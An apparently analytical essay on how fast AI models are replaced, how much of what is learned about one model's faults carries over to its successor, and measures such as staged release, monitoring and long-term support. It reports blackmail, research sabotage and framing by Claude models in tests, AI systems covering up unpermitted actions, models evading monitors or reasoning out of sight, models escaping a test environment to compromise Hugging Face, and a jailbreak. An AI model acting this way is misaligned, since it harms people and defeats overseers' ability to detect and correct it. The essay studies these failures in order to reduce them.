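Google's rate fell by more than 90% between the two models. Voss reports that Carbon had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it did not get a low rate by declining to answer nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that scored 1%, probably did. Carbon was tested on a newer version, so the two Google figures are not strictly comparable, but the change of version probably doesn't account for such a large drop.

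Anthropic's models show no such improvement. The hallucination rate was the same for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and higher for Fable 5, which belongs to a different line. A rough calculation from a later Artificial Analysis results page puts Fable 5.1's rate at about 73%. The model answered 67% of questions correctly and had a net score of 43 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), so it must have got 24% wrong and declined 9%. The same page implies a rate of about 60% or more for Fable 5, well above the 48% published in June. The version or settings of the test therefore clearly make a large difference, and the 73% does not prove that Fable got worse.

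A model with a high rate can also know more. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the page, and the questions a more knowledgeable model fails to answer correctly are likely to be harder. Still, three years after OpenAI used reports of wrong answers to improve GPT-4, its GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to most of the questions it did not answer correctly. Google's result suggests that lessons can carry over to later models, but developers can know about a fault for several generations without removing it.

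### Why a fix can be narrow

Replacement may lose lessons because a fix often works only in situations like the one that prompted it. Kutasov and colleagues saw this when they tried to train the misbehaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They first had Claude write thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried replies that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and finally a quite different kind of example, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice.

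| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons in the replies | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The three tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime. Training on the advice examples matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though those examples least resembled the tests. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on audits that the researchers had kept separate.

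The same difference appeared in released models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the ones in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models in situations very different from those dilemmas. Blackmail scores alone would have made Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 look about equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

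Small changes to the better method also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%. A later team that remembered the general lesson but forgot details like this one could lose most of the benefit.

Their explanation of the original fault shows how a new ability can make an old fix inadequate. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough while people mostly used Claude for conversation, but it was not enough for a model that could read a company's email and act by itself. Years of chat had provided a great deal of exposure, but not to that kind of use.

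In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's efforts to understand what happens inside its models, writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. AI systems, including Claude, have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and have attacked real people's computer systems, which a chatbot without tools could hardly have done.

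Some methods for catching faults are also becoming less effective. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The detection probability d can therefore fall from one model to the next, even if the developer's staff and tools stay the same.

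The two accounts from Anthropic are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalises well, but they had to try many kinds of data to find it, and they mostly experimented on small or medium-sized models. Lindsey is judging alignment training in general, in a post that argues for more of his own team's research.

OpenAI has reported a less encouraging experiment. One method that worked for Anthropic was training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested a related idea on a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second on as many documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through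 the same reasoning training.

The copy trained on documents about good behaviour did best on multiple-choice questions close to those documents, as expected. On most of the chat tests it did about as well as the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour, and on tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three copies did not differ significantly overall. In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, the benefit had lasted through further training. These results do not contradict each other, because the teams used different documents and models, and OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. They suggest that a method that works for one developer's models may do little for another's.

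Even an exact copy of a fix may have a different effect in a successor model whose earlier training has changed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were first trained on.

Shared training can also pass faults from one model to the next. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, so the new model was at risk of picking up the habit.

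### A number for carry-over

The disagreement is easier to see as a formula. Let E₁ be the old model's exposure and E₂ the new model's. If a fraction r of the old exposure still tells people something about the new model, the new model's useful exposure U is

U = E₂ + r × E₁

A task on the old model is as informative as a task on the new one when r = 1, and uninformative when r = 0.

Suppose the old model completed a million tasks without a certain kind of failure, and the new one has completed 10,000 in its first week, also without it. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the new model's failure rate is about 3/U:

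| r | Useful exposure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 910,000 | 1 in 303,000 |
| 0.1 | 110,000 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

If r is 0.1, the new model must complete 810,000 tasks of its own before its record is as good as it would have been in the first week at r = 0.9. At 10,000 tasks a week, that takes 81 weeks, or about 19 months. The typical model in the withdrawal table was available for only 13 months.

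Lessons can also pass through several models. If each one receives the same exposure E, and a fraction r survives every change of model, the useful exposure when a model is superseded is

U = E + rE + r²E + … = E / (1 − r)

Suppose two developers each send 12 million tasks a year to their newest model. One releases a model every three months, so each model receives 3 million tasks. The other releases one a year, so each model receives all 12 million. If both developers change their models by the same amount over a year, the annual release is as big a step as four quarterly ones. Its carry-over is therefore r⁴, where r is the carry-over for one quarterly release.

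| r between quarterly models | Useful exposure of a quarterly model when superseded | Useful exposure of an annual model when superseded | Loss from faster replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 million | 35 million | 14% |
| 0.5 | 6 million | 13 million | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 million | 12 million | 72% |

At r = 0.9 the faster developer loses little. Its quarterly model even starts with more useful exposure than the annual model, 27 million tasks' worth against 23 million, because the smaller step preserves more. At r = 0.1 the quarterly model still starts ahead, with about 330,000 against 1,200, but both amounts are tiny. By the time it is replaced, it has less than a third of the annual model's useful exposure.

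The formula is a simplification because it uses a single value of r for every fault. Experience with invented references may carry over well while experience with file deletion does not. The value of r probably also falls as E₁ grows, because the first thousand tasks on an old model may reveal a lot about its successor, but no number of further tasks can show what the developer changed between the two.

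### What evidence would estimate r

A developer could estimate r by checking how well the old model's record predicts the new model's behaviour. It would measure the rates of many kinds of failure on the old model, use them to forecast the rates on the new one, and then see how much testing of the new model alone would give equally accurate forecasts. If a million tasks on the old model predict as well as 200,000 on the new one, r is 0.2. The developer would need to do this separately for each use, such as coding, customer service or medical records, and over several changes of model, because some point releases may resemble their predecessors far more than others do.

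OpenAI already has some of the necessary data from its simulated deployments. For GPT-5.4, the assumption that nothing had changed since the previous model worked as well overall as the simulation did. The previous model's record therefore had some value, but this result does not give a figure for r.

That calculation would not show whether the developer's fixes work. To find out, the developer could train two copies of a new model, one with the fixes prompted by its predecessor's failures and one without, and test both on the original failures and on related situations not used in training. Suppose the copy without the fixes fails 20% of the related tests. If the copy with them fails 2%, the fixes have removed 90% of those failures, but if it fails 18%, they have removed only 10%, even if it passes every original test. Training two copies of a frontier model would be very expensive, so a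 developer would probably have to use smaller models and assume that the results hold for larger ones. Chen and colleagues found that their fixes carried over to larger models, though only up to 4.7 times the size.

Until somebody publishes such measurements, any value of r is a guess. It is probably high for a point release that does the same work as its predecessor, and for faults that already have good tests. It could be close to zero for faults that come with a model's new abilities, such as using new tools or working for hours without supervision.

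### Whether a little-used model can do much harm

A low r might not matter if slow adoption limits the damage as well as the learning. If a model has a fault that appears in one of every 10,000 tasks and a hospital gives it 30,000 tasks, the hospital can expect about three failures, compared with none if it never deploys the model. Harm rises with exposure, so if a model is withdrawn before most organisations have used it, many of its faults may go undiscovered because they hurt nobody.

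This reply draws on a broader view of AI's effects that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained "normal" technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan develop that view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit how fast it affects society more than progress in capabilities will.

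They take a middle position, rejecting both the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that existing institutions are fixed and technology will fit around them. For example, they accept that slow clinical trials could delay AI-designed drugs, but go on to ask how testing could become faster.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they do not argue that slow adoption makes those models safe. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience fits the problem here quite well because, if r is low and models change every few months, an organisation cannot rely on anyone having found the faults in its current model. It therefore needs to be able to notice and recover from a failure that nobody has seen before.

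Low use also limits harm only when each failure does little damage. If a million people each lose $10 to a bad answer, the total loss is $10 million, but one person with working instructions for a cyberattack could do more damage than that. arrowtsx.dev attributes the US government's restriction of Claude Fable 5 to a single jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would have done nothing to contain that jailbreak, whether or not it was as dangerous as the government feared.

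A model can also cause harm before it has customers. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Once a model can act on outside systems, a mistake in a test can affect people who never chose to use it.

Organisations may also trust a new model because its predecessor did well. Suppose a shop's staff check every refund for the first three months after an AI system goes live, find very few mistakes, and then check only a random 5%. When the shop moves to a new model, it keeps the 5% rate without considering a return to full checks. If the new model has a fault that the old one lacked, about 19 bad refunds will get through for each one that staff catch. The shop is behaving as though r were close to 1. A predecessor's record is often a poor guide, as suggested by the 45% in VentureBeat's survey whose company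 had to rework the application or go back after a swap.

With the figures in the earlier example, a firm that assumes r is 0.9 when it is really 0.1 will put its upper bound on the failure rate at one in 303,000. The correct bound is one in 37,000, about eight times as high. Little use would then coincide with weak checks, and the reply that a little-used model does little harm would no longer hold for that firm.

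### Failures too severe to learn from

A more basic objection is that some failures leave no chance to correct them. An AI system might help someone start a pandemic, or escape its developer's control and resist being shut down. Iterative deployment depends on failures happening while they are still small enough to fix. It cannot help if the first failure is irreversible, however high r is and however long each model stays in use. Weaker models could complete billions of tasks safely only because they were not capable of causing such a disaster.

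Training against visible failures could make the danger harder to detect. If a developer removes each kind of misbehaviour as it appears, the observed rate may fall to zero while the model can still misbehave in untested situations. Sonnet 4.5 is a mild example, because it showed almost no blackmail in the test but misbehaved more elsewhere than its successors did.

But a developer that has only one chance with a dangerous model can still learn from weaker ones beforehand. The blackmail took place in a fictional company and hurt nobody, yet it led Anthropic to find a gap in its training and ways to close it. Kutasov and colleagues say that models are not yet capable enough for failures like this to pose catastrophic risks, and they want researchers to find as many of these failures as possible while that is still true. Researchers can run such experiments without releasing a model publicly,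 so they can test situations that would be too dangerous to discover through use.

How much they help depends on r between the last model that could not cause an irreversible disaster and the first that could, which is where r is hardest to measure. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how their methods work as models become more capable, and they say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger takes a similar position in his post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

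## Ways to give each model more time in use

Customers also have reasons to want models to last longer. In September 2026 The Register reported Gartner's complaint that AI models with six-month lives and no legacy support don't meet the needs of large organisations. Most models last longer than six months, though several recent Gemini models lasted less than five. iStart's *AI isn’t ready* quotes Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer, who called OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta "fully innovation ready, but not fully enterprise ready".

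### Long-term support

Supporting models for longer would increase R, the time from release to withdrawal. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of organisations with high AI maturity keep AI projects running for at least three years. If each model is available for the median of 389 days, an application that went live on the day its model came out would have to change models twice in three years. One that went live eight months after its model came out would have to change three times, even if every replacement was released on the day of the change.

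Ordinary software companies often deal with this by supporting some versions for much longer than others. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, releases a new version every six months and supports most of them for nine months. Every two years, it releases a long-term support version that gets security updates for five years. The nearest equivalents for frontier models are Amazon's later end date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the dedicated capacity that OpenAI may sell.

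The main cost of keeping models on sale for longer is hardware. An old model needs some hardware ready even when it gets few requests, so its cost doesn't fall in proportion to its traffic. A developer that releases a model in one line every 87 days and keeps each for 389 days has about 389/87, or 4.5, on sale at any time. If it kept every model for three years, it would have about 12.6. If it kept one model a year for three years and the rest for 389 days, it would have about 6.4.

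Old AI models are harder to repair than old Ubuntu releases. Canonical can close a security hole in an old release while leaving almost everything else alone, but retraining a model to remove a fault gives customers a new version to test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI supported GPT-5.6 Sol for five years, customers would keep access to the weaker model for that long, and so would any attacker with an account. OpenAI could strengthen the filters around it, but stricter filters also block legitimate work.

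Supporting a model for extra years adds little exposure if few people keep using it. If most traffic goes to models less than two months old, as Cawley reports, long-term support would serve a minority. That minority could include the hospitals and banks whose experience is otherwise missing, which would make its evidence valuable despite the low volume of use. The evidence would still come after the successor's release, so it could help only with later models.

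### Releasing in stages

A developer can start with a few users and widen access as it becomes more confident. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws:

| Date in 2026 | Who got access | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations, to Claude Mythos Preview | Selected to secure critical software |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
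| 9 June | The general public, to Claude Fable 5; existing partners, to Mythos 5 | For the public version, safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse |
| November | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, to Mythos 5.2 | Admission to a trusted access programme |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first group. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the second stage, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the latest terms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has filters that pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

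Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking its safeguards to help decide whether they were ready. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Other outside testers had found none on long agentic tasks either, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic set the filters cautiously and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

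These conditions addressed misuse, not how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary work. The partners' experience was also narrow: they had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, which is good evidence of what Mythos Preview could do but shows little about how it would handle an insurance claim. The model Anthropic released to the public was also newer, so the partners' experience with Mythos Preview was relevant only as far as it applied to the newer model.

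The last step was quick. On 2 June Anthropic said that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it announced that its safeguards were robust enough. The 150 new organisations had at most a week to use the model before that announcement, so their experience can hardly have influenced the decision.

OpenAI's first stage for GPT-6 Astra was shorter still. It began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A day later, OpenAI was extending access to Business and Pro customers (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), though it restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions for longer. A one-day stage is long enough for users to notice deleted files, but too short to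 reveal faults that take them weeks to recognise.

A developer could instead open each stage of the release only after a set number of tasks without a serious failure. Suppose 50 partners each run 100 tasks a day and check every result. By the rule of three, they would need 30,000 tasks without a serious failure, or six days, to put an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate. A bound of one in a million would take three million tasks, or 600 days. This approach is therefore practical only for catching fairly common faults. It also delays access for everyone outside the first group, so most customers get less time with the model unless the developer delays its successor too.

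### Slower releases

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 after a serious accident. In July, models it was testing escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training, along with other frontier work, for two weeks. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August, after setting stricter security requirements.

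Anthropic took a different view in August, saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's decision and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

When a developer delays a model, the previous one stays the newest for longer, so its S goes up. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) describes one such delay, that of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. If that model had come out with the cheaper versions of GPT-6.1, GPT-6 Astra would have had a successor after 26 days instead of 75.

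Those 49 extra days help a firm that needs five weeks to swap models, but not a hospital that needs eight months to go live. The hospital would get three months of use before a successor arrives only if the release interval were about 333 days, nearly four times the current median.

A developer that waits that long could fall behind. "The leaderboards keep changing every quarter", Gartner's Arun Chandrasekaran told Shilovsky (2026) in *New AI era defined by agents, rising costs and maturity gaps*. Waiting alone also may not protect the public for long. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

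### Keeping models inside the company

Some people at the leading developers want to go further and not release the strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many staff no longer believe the two companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders expect to find a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Insiders are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This is enough evidence that the debate is happening, but it doesn't show how widely employees share the fear.

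OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said its responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. It also said it may slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

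The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point, since the models responsible were unreleased. Heavy internal use is also already happening. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests without intending to sell.

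Withholding a model from the public reduces both public harm and public evidence of its faults, because both come from use. Suppose a fault does harm once in 100,000 tasks. In 100 million public tasks, it would do harm about 1,000 times, and if 1% of those cases were reported and traced, the developer would learn of about ten. In a million internal tasks, it would do harm about ten times, and if staff reported half of those cases, the developer would learn of about five. Internal use would then reveal half as many cases with a hundredth of the harm, which is a much better result for both the developer and the public.

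But if the fault appears only in work with hospital records, the developer's staff will never trigger it. It will then cause no harm and produce no evidence during internal use, but it will still be there if the developer later releases that model or one built from it. In either case, outside researchers and customers can't test an unreleased model, so they have to rely on what the company chooses to disclose. A long period of internal use also makes the next public release a bigger jump, so experience with the last public model is a poorer guide to the new one.

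### Finding more in the same time

Better detection lets a developer learn more from a model's short time in use, though it doesn't extend that time. If a developer raises d, the probability of detecting a failure, from 1% to 10%, it can learn about as much in nine days as it previously did in 90.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all public use in which GPT-6 Astra operates tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its authority, and can stop a task. They sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work. Astra also sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors in tests where OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

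Since Fable 5, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that capability or higher, including traffic through cloud platforms. It uses the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms, and promises not to train on it. Some businesses will dislike this loss of privacy. Thirty days is also too short for harms that take months to appear. If a loan takes 180 days to default, as in the earlier example, Anthropic will normally have deleted the original requests five months before, and only the bank's own records can show what went wrong.

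### Faster swaps and advance approval

The remaining measures would let organisations start using a new model sooner. Firms that keep up with new releases repeat the weeks of engineering recorded in Marshall's survey every few months. Much of the testing is probably similar from one firm to the next, so firms could share it.

Suppose 50 hospitals each contribute 200 past cases with known right answers. Passing all 200 cases from one hospital would put a model's failure rate below 1.5%, while passing all 10,000 would put it below 0.03%, as long as the hospitals do similar work. Each new failure at one hospital could become a test for the other 49, which they could reuse when the model changes. The hospitals would first have to agree on what counts as a right answer and remove patients' details.

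OpenAI does something like this internally, testing new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds. It is also working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. But shared tests can become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a private version from 20 flaws made public more recently. Hospitals would likewise need to keep some cases private and replace them regularly.

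Approval can take longer than testing, and here medical regulation offers a precedent. An American company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally needs the FDA to review the change first. Since a law of December 2022, the FDA can instead approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA guidance from 2024 on AI devices asks for three things:

- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
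- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, tests, pass marks and how updates reach users
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The company can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the updated device passes the required tests. For example, a plan for software that detects bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, but it would not allow the company to start selling the software for detecting tumours, because a new intended use needs its own review. Significant changes to the plan itself generally need review too.

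A bank could write a similar plan for its own risk committee. The committee might approve in advance any point release from the same supplier that passes 2,000 past cases and then handles 5% of live work for two weeks without a serious error. A new supplier, a new task or access to another system would still need full review. If this cut validation from at least three months to three weeks, the bank would get about 66 days of use from a typical model before its successor arrived, instead of none.

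Such a plan works best for common faults. A model that passes all 2,000 test cases could still have a failure rate of up to one in 667. The FDA's approach is also designed for companies that control their own updates. A hospital software company that relies on another company's frontier model can't describe how the next model will differ, so its plan would have to depend almost entirely on the tests.

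### What each measure changes

| Measure | Quantity it changes | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term support | Increases time to withdrawal (R) | Common in ordinary software. GPT-4 was available for over three and a half years, so it is feasible for models. It adds no use before the successor. |
| Staged release | Reduces early exposure, and delays most customers' start | Anthropic tested its safeguards before widening access, but partners' use was narrow and the public got a newer model. |
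| Slower release | Increases the previous model's release interval (S) | GPT-6 Astra probably gained about 49 days. Slow adopters would need a far longer delay. |
| Internal use only | Cuts public exposure to zero | Prevents harm from public use, but unreleased models compromised Hugging Face. |
| Monitoring and data retention | Increases detection (d) | OpenAI and Anthropic both use them. Astra sometimes evaded monitors in tests, and 30 days of records miss slow harms. |
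| Shared test suites | Reduce swap time and preserve lessons | OpenAI reuses its own tests. The case for sharing them between customers is mostly theoretical. |
| Advance approval of changes | Reduces the time spent on review | The FDA accepts it for AI medical devices. Its value for frontier models is still a matter of analogy. |
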